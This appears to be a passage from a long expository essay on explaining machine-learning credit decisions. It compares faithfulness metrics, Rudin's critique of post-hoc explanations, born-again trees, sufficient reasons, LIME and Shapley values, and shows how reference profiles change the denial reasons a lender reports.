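Small random noise keeps the altered record close to the real one, but it can miss a decisive factor. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever its first input is above zero and ignores its second input. When both inputs equal 2, only the first matters. But noise too weak to push it below zero leaves the output unchanged, so PGI scores the right and wrong explanations the same. Setting the noise correctly would require knowing the right explanation beforehand. This is a serious weakness for credit because boosted trees consist entirely of such thresholds.

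### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect the measures to conflict. They rewrite eight measures in a common three-part form: a set of comparisons between the real record and altered ones, a rule for judging the model's response to each, and a way of combining the judgments into one score. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, in which the named factors are removed, and gives a better result when the model's score falls further. Infidelity averages the explanation's errors in predicting the model's response over many comparisons.

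They also prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse each other's rankings. In their four-input example, three attributions each score best on a different measure. The model is ordinary in that switching on an input never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the measures differ. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. The measures might all estimate the same quantity, with different amounts of error. Or faithfulness might be a single requirement that remains incomplete until someone states what the explanation claims. They favour the third reason. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).

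They argue that nobody can check whether a statement is accurate without knowing what it means. A list such as "utilisation, delinquency" could mean that the denial depended on these factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these factors were enough to produce the denial, which sufficiency tests. Both measures can give correct results for the same notice.

This is persuasive for the measures the paper studied, but the method partly guarantees the result because it includes only measures that depend on the model through its outputs. The framework therefore leaves out the rival view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. The paper limits its conclusion to the kinds of measure it examined.

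If they are right, the way an explanation will be used should determine how to test it. For adverse action notices, they consider the notice's form, the rules on its content and its purposes. All three are reasons to compare the applicant with someone close to the approval standard, because a notice explains why the applicant fell short of it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference profile, although its published example uses a favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each input.

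In the toy model, changing the reference profile can make the two measures agree. So far the reference has been a spotless applicant with log-odds of −8. The approved files closest to the cutoff have log-odds of −2.5 and contain both a delinquency and many inquiries. If the reference is instead an applicant with those two problems but a long history and low utilisation, removing a factor means giving the denied applicant this person's value. The notice "short history, utilisation", which had the worst comprehensiveness in the table, now ties for the best with a fall of 4. Its sufficiency gap is 0, the best possible, because the two applicants differ only in those two factors. A real model would have many different applicants near the cutoff, so the result would rarely be this clear.

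Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects. With the spotless reference, the Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so under the Wells Fargo procedure the notice names the delinquency and the inquiries but not utilisation. Yet changing utilisation alone would bring approval, while changing either of the named factors alone would not. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one separately would avoid this omission, but it fails when a model adds a single penalty for having either of two problems and the applicant has both. Removing one problem leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes the penalty to neither.

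### Are the measures simply unreliable?

A harsher view is that the measures disagree because they do not work. Prompted by earlier evidence that explanation methods disagree with one another, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the US bank Capital One compared PGI with two other measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. They used one synthetic and four public datasets in the row-and-column format that lenders use. Ablation disturbs inputs in order of their claimed importance and records how quickly the model's predictions deteriorate. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with that of other sets. The three measures' rankings showed little agreement.

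An experiment on a logistic regression is more damaging to these measures than their disagreement, which could mean that each tests a different claim. The researchers took each input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its value, then assigned a growing share of these correct explanations to the wrong records. A sound measure's score should worsen steadily as that share grows, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were misassigned, and PGI did not change consistently.

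PGI probably failed because, in a logistic regression, a small change to an input moves the log-odds by the coefficient times the change, whatever the person's own value is. An explanation therefore scores well on PGI by naming the inputs with the largest coefficients. These are the same for everybody, so swapping two people's explanations need not lower the score. If this is the cause, PGI measured something real but of little use to a rejected applicant, who needs to know what counted against them in particular.

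Agarwal and colleagues found similar results when they tested explanation methods on 1,000 records of home-equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO. For logistic regression, they treated the coefficients as the correct explanation. Methods that report the model's slope agreed perfectly with the coefficients, although they would give every rejected applicant the same ranking of reasons. Gradient × Input ranks inputs by coefficient times value, which Barr and colleagues regard as the correct explanation. It scored 0.21 for picking the right top inputs, little better than the 0.15 for random guesses. SHAP scored 0.20 and LIME 0.91.

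SHAP measures contributions relative to a reference profile and is not designed to recover coefficients, so its low scores don't show that it is almost worthless for credit. The two research teams used the same type of model but scored the explanations against incompatible reference answers. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives another reason for caution about such rankings, which is that a measure may favour methods that resemble it. LIME, for example, alters inputs, as many of the measures do.

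Other failures are harder to excuse. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues found that PGI ranked random numbers above one version of an established attribution method. The order of the results also changed with the type of noise and with k, the number of top inputs that receive noise. A lender could reasonably base k on the number of reasons in a notice, but the notice gives no basis for choosing the type of noise, so the lender could pick whichever type made its explanations score best.

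Other studies have also found that faithfulness measures can conflict or be unreliable. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, by Chan, Kong and Liang, found that measures for text models disagreed about which explanations were more faithful. In 2025 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". For explanations that language models write in words, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures gave opposite results on 48% of cases in one set of test questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

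That advice is sensible but insufficient, because averaging measures doesn't help if they all test the wrong claim. A lender should decide what claim to make in its notice and choose a measure that tests it. It can then try the measure on a scorecard, where it knows how many points an applicant lost on each characteristic. If the measure can't distinguish the real reasons from random ones there, it has failed, whatever claim the lender makes. Passing is weaker evidence, because an ordinary scorecard has no joint effects, and joint effects are where the measures disagreed in the toy model.

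## Is an explanation that differs from the model bound to be wrong?

Measuring the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations is worthwhile only if some of them could score well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that they cannot be completely faithful. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, and she urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead. Much of the later debate responds to her paper.

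### Rudin's argument

By an explanation, Rudin means a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original model.
2. Nobody would then need the original, since the explanation could take its place.
3. If a lender really does need its black box, any explanation of it must therefore be inaccurate for some applicants.
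4. Nobody can know for certain which applicants those are, so nobody can trust the explanation, or the black box behind it.

This argument applies however good the software is, but it depends on two assumptions, both of which are false for some credit models. The first is that a model too complex to read never has a readable equivalent. The second is that an explanation must reproduce everything a model does to be fully accurate about a single decision.

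Rudin also objects that even when an explanation model gives the same answers as a black box, it can use completely different inputs. Her example is software that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data she had seen, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that people will be arrested because they are black.

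Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a curved effect of age, so its race term may have made up part of the difference. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

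Her objection about inputs is the more serious one for American lenders, because the legal question is which factors the model scored. A lender can avoid the crudest version of this problem by building the explanation only from inputs its model takes, but the explanation can still rely heavily on an input the model barely uses.

### What 90% agreement means for a denied applicant

A global surrogate, which imitates the black box for all applicants, is the clearest example of what Rudin criticizes. To fit a surrogate tree, an analyst runs the black box on a large number of credit files and trains a small decision tree to predict the black box's decisions rather than who actually repaid. The analyst then runs both models on new files and counts how often they agree.

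Leo Breiman and Nong Shang built trees in roughly this way in 1996. Later researchers have tried better rules for choosing the splits, genetic algorithms, and extra training files that the software picks as it goes. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) write in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that none of these methods guarantees that the tree will behave like the original.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, she says, and nobody can trust them. Even 90% may be optimistic, since the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests of feature-attribution methods in which the best only approached 85% agreement with the black box.

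For a denied applicant, the figure can mean even less than Rudin suggests. If a lender denies 10% of its applicants, a "surrogate" that approves everybody agrees with the lender's model 90% of the time but is wrong about every denial. Or suppose the lender denies 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a more sensible surrogate disagrees with the model about 100. If the model denied all 100, the surrogate would have approved half of the applicants who are owed reasons. A lender should at least calculate the agreement rate separately for denied applicants.

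An explanation and its model can also differ mainly on unusual applicants. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based only on their grades and admission test scores. A straight-line approximation of the network works well for typical applicants. But it implies that someone with an excellent test score of 175 needs a grade average of only about 3.0. The network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the approximation would aim too low.

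A lender can check whether a surrogate's decision matches the black box's by running both models on the applicant's file. If the surrogate approves someone whom the black box denied, the lender knows not to take that person's reasons from the surrogate. Rudin's claim that nobody can know where an explanation fails is therefore too pessimistic about errors of this kind. It is harder to detect when a surrogate reaches the same decision as the black box for different reasons.

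Suppose an analyst fits a tree with only two levels of splits to the toy model's sixteen possible files. The tree will split on length of history and utilisation, and deny everyone who has both a short history and high utilisation. It agrees with the model on fifteen of the sixteen files (94%), including every file that the model denies. But someone with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency would not learn from the tree that the delinquency mattered. Without the delinquency, that person's log-odds would be −4 and the lender would approve the loan.

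### Models with an exact simple equivalent

Better surrogates would shrink these errors, and for some models they can remove them all, contrary to what Rudin's argument implies. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on each case. Vidal and colleagues looked for a single tree that makes the same decision as the forest on every possible input. They called it a "born-again" tree, a term they took from Breiman and Shang.

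Such a tree always exists, because a forest can distinguish only a limited number of cases. Each split compares an input with a threshold, such as utilisation of 60%. If the trees in a forest use three thresholds for utilisation in total, only four ranges of utilisation can affect the decision. Together, the thresholds for all the inputs divide the possible files into a finite number of boxes, and every file in a box gets the same decision.

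The difficult part is finding the smallest tree that is right in every box. The algorithm splits the boxes into two groups at a threshold, finds the best tree for each group, and compares the result with those from other thresholds. It stores each answer so it never solves the same group twice.

Vidal and colleagues tried this on FICO credit data with 10,459 records and 17 inputs. They built forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, and repeated this ten times. The table gives average sizes for the credit data and three of their other datasets. A leaf is an end point of a tree.

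| Data | Leaves in the ten original trees | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 |

On the credit data, the single tree was smaller than the forest it replaced and took about a quarter of a second to find. Its depth, the number of splits on its longest route, averaged 8.6. The tree is readable, though not very brief, and it is a counterexample to the assumption that a complex model has no simple equivalent. The tree equivalent to the breast cancer forest is just as exact, but with 890 leaves it is too large to serve as an explanation.

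The researchers could make the trees even smaller by cutting off branches that no training record had reached. This reduced one version of the credit tree from 71 leaves to 16, and its accuracy in predicting repayment stayed at 69.7%. But a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, because a new applicant with an unusual combination of values could fall into a region where the two disagree.

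These forests were tiny compared with a production model with hundreds of trees. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. A faster version of the algorithm, which keeps the guarantee but may return a larger tree than necessary, took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 inputs and more than 130,000 records.

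A born-again tree also reproduces only the model's decisions, not its scores. In the toy model, five leaves are enough to reproduce every decision, but reproducing every log-odds value takes twelve. Like any rule that matches only the decisions, the five-leaf tree cannot rank the delinquency against the inquiries.

Some boosted models can be rewritten as a scorecard that gives exactly the same scores. A boosted model is a sum of trees, and if every tree has a single split, each tree depends on only one factor. Adding together all the trees that split on utilisation gives one table of points for utilisation, and doing the same for every other factor completes the scorecard.

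Trees with two levels of splits work in much the same way. Suppose a tree splits on length of history first, then on utilisation if the history is short and on inquiries if it is long. The tree involves three factors, but its output is the sum of two parts. One part applies only to short histories and varies with utilisation, and the other applies only to long histories and varies with inquiries. Each part fits in a two-way table. So the whole model, even if it has a thousand trees, can be written as

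log-odds = constant + one-factor effects + two-factor effects

The toy model's formula has this form, with one two-factor effect for history and utilisation and one-factor effects for delinquency and inquiries. The method is limited by the number and size of its tables. A model with 17 inputs can have up to 136 two-factor tables, and one with 300 inputs can have up to 44,850. Each further level of splits can add another factor to a table, and few people could make sense of a table with five or six dimensions.

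There is also more than one way to write the same sum. The toy model adds 4 when a short history and high utilisation occur together. An equivalent version adds 2 for each and subtracts 2 when only one of them is present. Every output stays the same, but utilisation now seems to have an effect of its own. An exact formula therefore doesn't determine how much of a joint effect belongs to each factor.

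Rudin could reply that a lender with a simple equivalent of its black box should deploy the equivalent instead. She says that a model with a completely faithful explanation would itself be interpretable. She also suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, as an exact equivalent would.

This is good advice, because a lender gains little by running the complicated version and has to maintain both. But anyone who gives this reply has abandoned the claim that explanations must be wrong. If two programs always produce the same output, a correct statement about how that output depends on the applicant's file is correct for both. The statement is a post-hoc explanation because the lender learned it from a separate procedure after building the model. Rudin's argument still holds for surrogates of models whose equivalents are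 too large to read, and that probably includes many of the models lenders use now.

### Reasons that are short and exactly true

An explanation can also be accurate without describing the whole model. In an appendix, Rudin gives the example of a model that denies a loan if any one of a list of conditions holds, such as at least four past accounts that went bad, or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The full list might run to several pages, but a denied applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, because that condition is enough for a denial whatever else is in her file.

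This shows that a completely accurate explanation of one decision can be far smaller than the model. Rudin presents the model as interpretable, so she is not being inconsistent.

Formal sufficient reasons extend this idea to models that aren't written as a list of conditions. A sufficient reason for a denial is a set of the applicant's own values that guarantees the denial, whatever values the other inputs take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any value would break the guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) applies sufficient reasons to boosted trees under their technical name, abductive explanations.

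The toy applicant, who has all four risk factors, has exactly two sufficient reasons:

- short history, high utilisation and a delinquency
- short history, high utilisation and many inquiries

Either set keeps the log-odds above the cutoff, whatever the fourth factor is. No smaller set is enough, because the toy model never denies an applicant with only two risk factors.

To find a sufficient reason, software can start with every value in the applicant's file fixed, then free them one at a time. Each time, it searches for a possible file that has the same fixed values but gets a different decision. If it finds one, it fixes the freed value again. Otherwise, the value was unnecessary and stays free. For boosted trees, the software does this by translating the trees, the file and the decision into logical formulas. The search covers every possible file, so it proves that the values still fixed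 at the end guarantee the decision.

Rudin's argument does not apply to an explanation such as "The model denies anyone with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency." This statement is true without exception, but it could never replace the model because it does not cover people who lack at least one of the three.

The main obstacle is computing time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes a 2021 proof by Izza and Marques-Silva that finding a minimal sufficient reason for a random forest is harder than a typical NP problem, at least in the worst case. The task is hard because showing that a set of items is sufficient requires proving that no file contradicts it, and showing that it is minimal requires finding a contradicting file for each item that could be dropped. Other researchers have extended the result to forests whose trees have unequal votes.

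According to *FAME* (2026), which proposes a faster method for neural networks, the problem is tractable for some types of model but hard for forests and neural networks. Much of the delay comes from testing inputs one after another, and *FAME* is designed to avoid fixing an order in which to test them. Computing the sufficient reason on a simple surrogate is quicker, but the guarantee may not hold for the model that made the decision. Researchers have also saved time by relaxing the definition, for example by accepting a set of inputs that settles the decision for nearly all files, but the explanation is then not certain to hold for every file.

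A lender with enough computing power would still have to choose which reason to report. If the software releases the toy applicant's inquiries first, it returns the set with the delinquency. If it releases the delinquency first, it returns the set with the inquiries. Both reasons are true, but only a short history and high utilisation appear in both. These two factors have the lowest Shapley values when the reference profile is a spotless applicant.

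*Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that sufficient reasons explain the decision and not the score. The set with the delinquency is the same whether or not the applicant also has many inquiries, although the default probability is 82% with many inquiries and 27% without. That may be enough for someone who was denied a loan, but not for someone who wants to know why their interest rate is so high.

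A more serious problem for American notices is that a sufficient reason can include one of the applicant's strengths. Suppose a scorecard gives someone log-odds of −2, just above the cutoff of −2.2, so she is denied. Her utilisation of 30% adds 0.5, while the average applicant's adds 1. If zero utilisation would add nothing, she would be approved with it, at −2.5. Every sufficient reason for her denial must then include her utilisation, although it was better than average. Both of the CFPB's example methods look for factors on which an applicant scored below average, so at least the one that uses the average of all applicants would leave utilisation out.

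A sufficient reason for a denial must guarantee the denial even if the other inputs took their best possible values, so it in effect compares the applicant with an ideal file. The guarantee may also have to hold for files that no real person could have, which can make the reason longer than necessary. Formal methods can therefore prove that a lender's claim is true, but it may not be the claim that belongs on the notice.

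### Can a false explanation still be a good one?

Some philosophers accept that most post-hoc explanations are partly false but deny that this is a fault. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that an explanation model works differently from the black box and sometimes produces different outputs, but denies that it therefore gives people little real understanding. Scientists routinely use models that contain deliberate falsehoods, known as idealisations. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.

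Fleisher thinks idealisations can help people understand a complicated system by making a model simple enough to follow, showing which factors can safely be ignored, and isolating the pattern someone is interested in. He argues that LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, does the same. It may treat an applicant's existing loans as irrelevant because only an enormous change in them would affect the decision. The loans are not literally irrelevant, but an applicant who could get approved by earning slightly more may be better off without that detail.

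This argument answers the general claim that inaccurate explanations are worthless, but it is less convincing for denial notices. The gas law is safe to use because people who use it know roughly when it fails. Fleisher himself says that setting a factor to zero conveys its irrelevance because a competent user sees at once that the zero is not meant literally. Rejected applicants can't see this, because they get a short list of reasons with no sign that software has set everything else to zero.

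Fleisher concedes that people who are denied a loan are owed a justification, and that a lender can tell them their income was too low only if that is what drove the decision. He also admits that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so successful uses may be rare for now. His defence therefore works better for a bank analyst who wants a general idea of how a model behaves than for a bank writing to an applicant.

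Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem and asks which falsehoods are acceptable. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, farms got a disproportionate share of the blame. The institute responsible later removed the assumption.

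Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation in which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check the gas law against this standard by putting the interactions between molecules back into the equations. At low pressure and high temperature, the answer hardly changes. Sullivan found that the leading feature-attribution and counterfactual methods often failed to meet this standard.

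Her test is useful to lenders because it applies to individual decisions. The two-level surrogate for the toy model ignores delinquencies. This omission is harmless for an applicant with a delinquency and many inquiries, because removing the delinquency alone would not change the decision. But if the applicant has few inquiries, removing the delinquency would lead to approval, so the omission is misleading.

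Fleisher's comparison with science also makes the lender's position look harder than it is. Biologists have to rely on models of bat evolution because they cannot rerun it. A lender has much less excuse for an untested idealisation, because it can run its credit model on any file as often as it likes and find out whether an omitted factor would have changed the decision.

Babic and Cohen take the least charitable view of post-hoc methods, arguing that people who ask for an explanation want the actual reasons for a decision and get a plausible rationalisation instead. They compare the methods to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why a judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but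 the clerk does not know whether the judge considered diplomas, and could just as easily have found an irrelevant pattern, such as everyone who got parole wearing a blue T-shirt.

This is a fair picture of a surrogate fitted to past decisions, but it is less fair to methods that experiment on the model. The clerk cannot ask the judge to decide the case again with a diploma in the file, but a lender can change one input and rerun its model. This is a causal test of what the output depends on, though it reveals nothing about the steps in between. It therefore partly answers Babic and Cohen's objection that explanation software has no causal picture of what happens inside a black box.

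Another of their examples is about consistency. A woman turns a man down after a date, saying she "won't date men under six feet", and a month later he sees her with a man who is 5′8″. He concludes that height was not the real reason. If a lender fitted a separate approximation to each case, rejected applicants could find similar inconsistencies by comparing their explanations. A formal sufficient reason would avoid this problem because it holds for everyone who matches it. For example, the toy lender will never approve anyone with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency.

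Babic and Cohen also discuss an argument by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that explanations need not give the actual reasons for a decision. On her view, a bank that uses a black box can justify a denial with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income or a poor credit score, even if that reason didn't lead to the denial. The decision only has to be defensible by the community's rules. Babic and Cohen answer that this changes the subject, since someone who asks why they were turned down is not asking for a list of acceptable grounds for denial.

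American lending law supports the view that an explanation should give the model's actual reasons. A bank could violate Regulation B by telling an applicant that her income was too low without knowing whether its model had counted income against her, even if her income was in fact low.

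## What do LIME and Shapley values report about a credit decision?

A lender that has to state its model's actual reasons will probably use LIME or Shapley values to find them. Both methods get their numbers by comparing the applicant's file with other files, and the choice of those files can change which reasons rank highest.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. A model with a complicated overall shape may be almost straight near a single case, just as a short piece of a curve is. LIME therefore creates artificial files, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to files that are close to the applicant's. It chooses the formula that minimises

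sum over the artificial files of closeness × (model's output − formula's output)²

plus a penalty for using too many inputs.

The details depend on the software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for data in rows and columns, which takes five steps:

1. Split each input into bins, normally four, with a quarter of the training records in each.
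2. Create artificial files by picking a bin at random for every input, then a random value within that bin.
3. Run the model on each artificial file.
4. Give each file the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of inputs that have left the applicant's own bin. The setting ν, or bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression whose inputs record only whether each value lies in the applicant's bin. The coefficients are the explanation.

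The regression uses only the bin each value falls in, so applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the artificial files. For example, the top bin for utilisation might run from 60% to 100%. The model might approve an applicant at 62% and deny one at 98%, but LIME would give both the same coefficients if their other inputs fell in the same bins.

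Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that inputs the model ignores get zero, again apart from random variation. But for tree models they found artefacts that could make the explanation misleading. Some bandwidths can also cancel a coefficient. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, shows that the fitted formula generally doesn't match the model's output near the case, even when the model is linear.

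The random sampling also causes uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out. A lender that ran LIME twice on the same applicant could get two different lists of reasons. Creating more artificial files reduces this problem but doesn't help the lender choose the bins or the bandwidth.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the artificial files and showing the result to the user.

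### A good fit with the wrong decisions

The toy model shows why a good fit is not enough. Its factors are either present or absent, so it needs no bins. Giving all sixteen possible files equal weight, which is what LIME does with a very large bandwidth, produces the formula

log-odds ≈ −9 + 2 (short history) + 2 (high utilisation) + 3 (delinquency) + 2.5 (many inquiries)

This formula has an R-squared of 0.85, so it accounts for 85% of the variation in the model's log-odds. Yet its decision differs from the model's on three of the sixteen files. It denies two files that the model approves, both with a delinquency, many inquiries and either a short history or high utilisation, but not both. It also approves the file with a short history, high utilisation and many inquiries, which is one of only three that the model denies.

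A smaller bandwidth changes the coefficients by giving more weight to files that resemble the applicant's. A short history adds 4 only when utilisation is high, so its coefficient is 4 times the weighted share of artificial files with high utilisation. When the bandwidth is so large that the weights are practically equal, that share is 50% and the coefficient is 2. At a bandwidth of about 0.48 the share is 90%, so history and utilisation get 3.6 each, while the delinquency stays at 3 and the inquiries at 2.5. A notice limited to two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries at the large bandwidth, and the short history and high utilisation at the small one.

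Each list correctly describes a linear fit to the same model. The small bandwidth is better for predicting the effect of changing one factor, and the large one for averaging over all possible files. LIME does not determine which list a denial notice should report.

### How Shapley values divide a gap

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a lending model, the players are the applicant's factors and the gain is the gap between the applicant's log-odds and those of a reference profile. The Shapley value of factor i is

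φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors and |S| is the number in the set S. v(S) is the model's log-odds for a file that has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value of factor i is therefore the average change in log-odds when i switches from the reference's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the factors can be switched one at a time.

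The toy applicant has all four risk factors, and the reference applicant has none. The factors can be switched from the reference's values to the applicant's in 24 orders. The delinquency always adds 3 to the model's output, and the inquiries always add 2.5. The short history adds 4 if utilisation has already switched to high, which happens in half of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, and so is utilisation's. The four values add up to 9.5, which is the gap between the applicant's 1.5 and the reference's −8.

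Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, which avoids counting it twice. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason to use them, but add that it supports ranking factors by Shapley value only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and American law does not require that meaning.

The Shapley calculation resembles LIME more than its origin suggests. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, both fit a linear formula and differ only in how they weight the files. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to files that have nearly all or nearly none of the applicant's values, and makes the formula match the model exactly for the applicant and the reference. In the toy model, it produces the same four coefficients as the equal-weight fit but a starting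 value of −8. Used as a surrogate, this formula still gets two of the sixteen decisions wrong.

The ranking also depends on the scale. If the lender uses default probabilities instead of log-odds, the spotless reference has a probability of 0.03% and the toy applicant 82%. The same formula gives the short history and high utilisation about 22 percentage points each, the delinquency 20 and the inquiries 17. History and utilisation move from the bottom of the list to the top because together they raise the probability more when the other problems are present. A bank can reasonably prefer log-odds because most credit models add up effects on that scale, but an applicant has no particular reason to.

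### Four references, four explanations

Changing the reference profile has an even larger effect. The table gives the toy applicant's Shapley values against four reference applicants, all of whom the lender would approve.

| Risk factors of the reference | Reference's log-odds | Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
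| delinquency, inquiries | −2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| short history, delinquency, inquiries | −2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| short history, high utilisation | −4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

A factor that the applicant shares with the reference gets zero, because switching it changes nothing. If the reference is an approved applicant who also has a delinquency and many inquiries, only history and utilisation get nonzero values. If the reference is instead an approved applicant with a short history and high utilisation, only the delinquency and inquiries do.

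The values in every row add up exactly to the gap between the applicant and the reference. This holds for any reference, so it doesn't show that a lender chose the right one, a point Sudjianto and Burakov also make about credit models. Vendors sometimes present the exact total as evidence of accuracy, but it shows only that the values account for the chosen comparison. The lender still has to justify that comparison.

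### A bank's procedure for denial reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2022) gives the most detailed published procedure for producing denial reasons this way. It uses baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant's file with a single reference profile and only requires running the model on mixtures of the two. The number of mixtures doubles with each extra input, but the researchers consider up to about 20 inputs manageable. Beyond that, they expect many inputs to be correlated and recommend merging them into fewer factors.

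They considered LIME unsuitable because the refused applicant and the reference may be far apart, and a formula fitted near one would then not describe the path to the other.

Their procedure works with any reference in the approval region. They write that common practice is to use an applicant with very favourable values, but they think percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant. It shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval, but it differs from one applicant to the next, which may be hard to explain to customers. The lender could also search for the closest approved profile while changing only the inputs that an applicant can most easily control.

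To demonstrate the method, the researchers simulated 50,000 credit card customers and trained a neural network to predict default from ten inputs. They set the cutoff at a default probability of 25% and compared applicants with a reference whose probability was 1.6%. The first refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The age of her credit accounted for 1.93 of the 3.24 gap in log-odds between her and the reference, or 59%, and her inquiries over the past 12 months accounted for another 31%. The second applicant had a probability of 85.8%, mostly because of delinquencies.

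The second case shows why the bank merges related inputs. Three of the ten inputs measured overdue debt and contributed 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, so credit age ranked third with 1.57. When merged into a single factor, overdue debt contributed 4.48, or 76% of the gap. The three separate values add up to 4.55 instead because the Shapley formula has to treat a group as one player. A lender therefore can't generally get a group's value by adding up the values of its inputs.

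In the first case, the reference was a very safe customer, far from the cutoff. The 25% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant's were −0.88, so she missed approval by only 0.22. The explanation covered a gap almost fifteen times as large. It accurately describes why she is riskier than the very safe customer, but the reasons might rank differently if the bank compared her with someone who had barely passed.

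### How the comparison group can change the leading reason

Sudjianto and Burakov tested how often this choice matters, again with simulated credit files. They trained a boosted-tree model, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed, chosen in two ways. One group was a random draw from applicants near the pass mark. The other contained the passing applicants most similar to the refused one, measured by how often the two files reached the same end points in the model's trees.

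Switching from the random comparison group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. With the same comparison group, the leading reason was the same under the trained model and the formula that generated the data for 93% of applicants.

One refused applicant had a recent, serious delinquency and used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large.

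| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share of group with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Contribution of other factors | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

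When the applicant was compared with the random group, delinquency was the leading reason, and revolving credit (card balances and limits) counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, so the applicant stood out more for using a larger share of the limit. Both calculations used the same model and the same applicant file.

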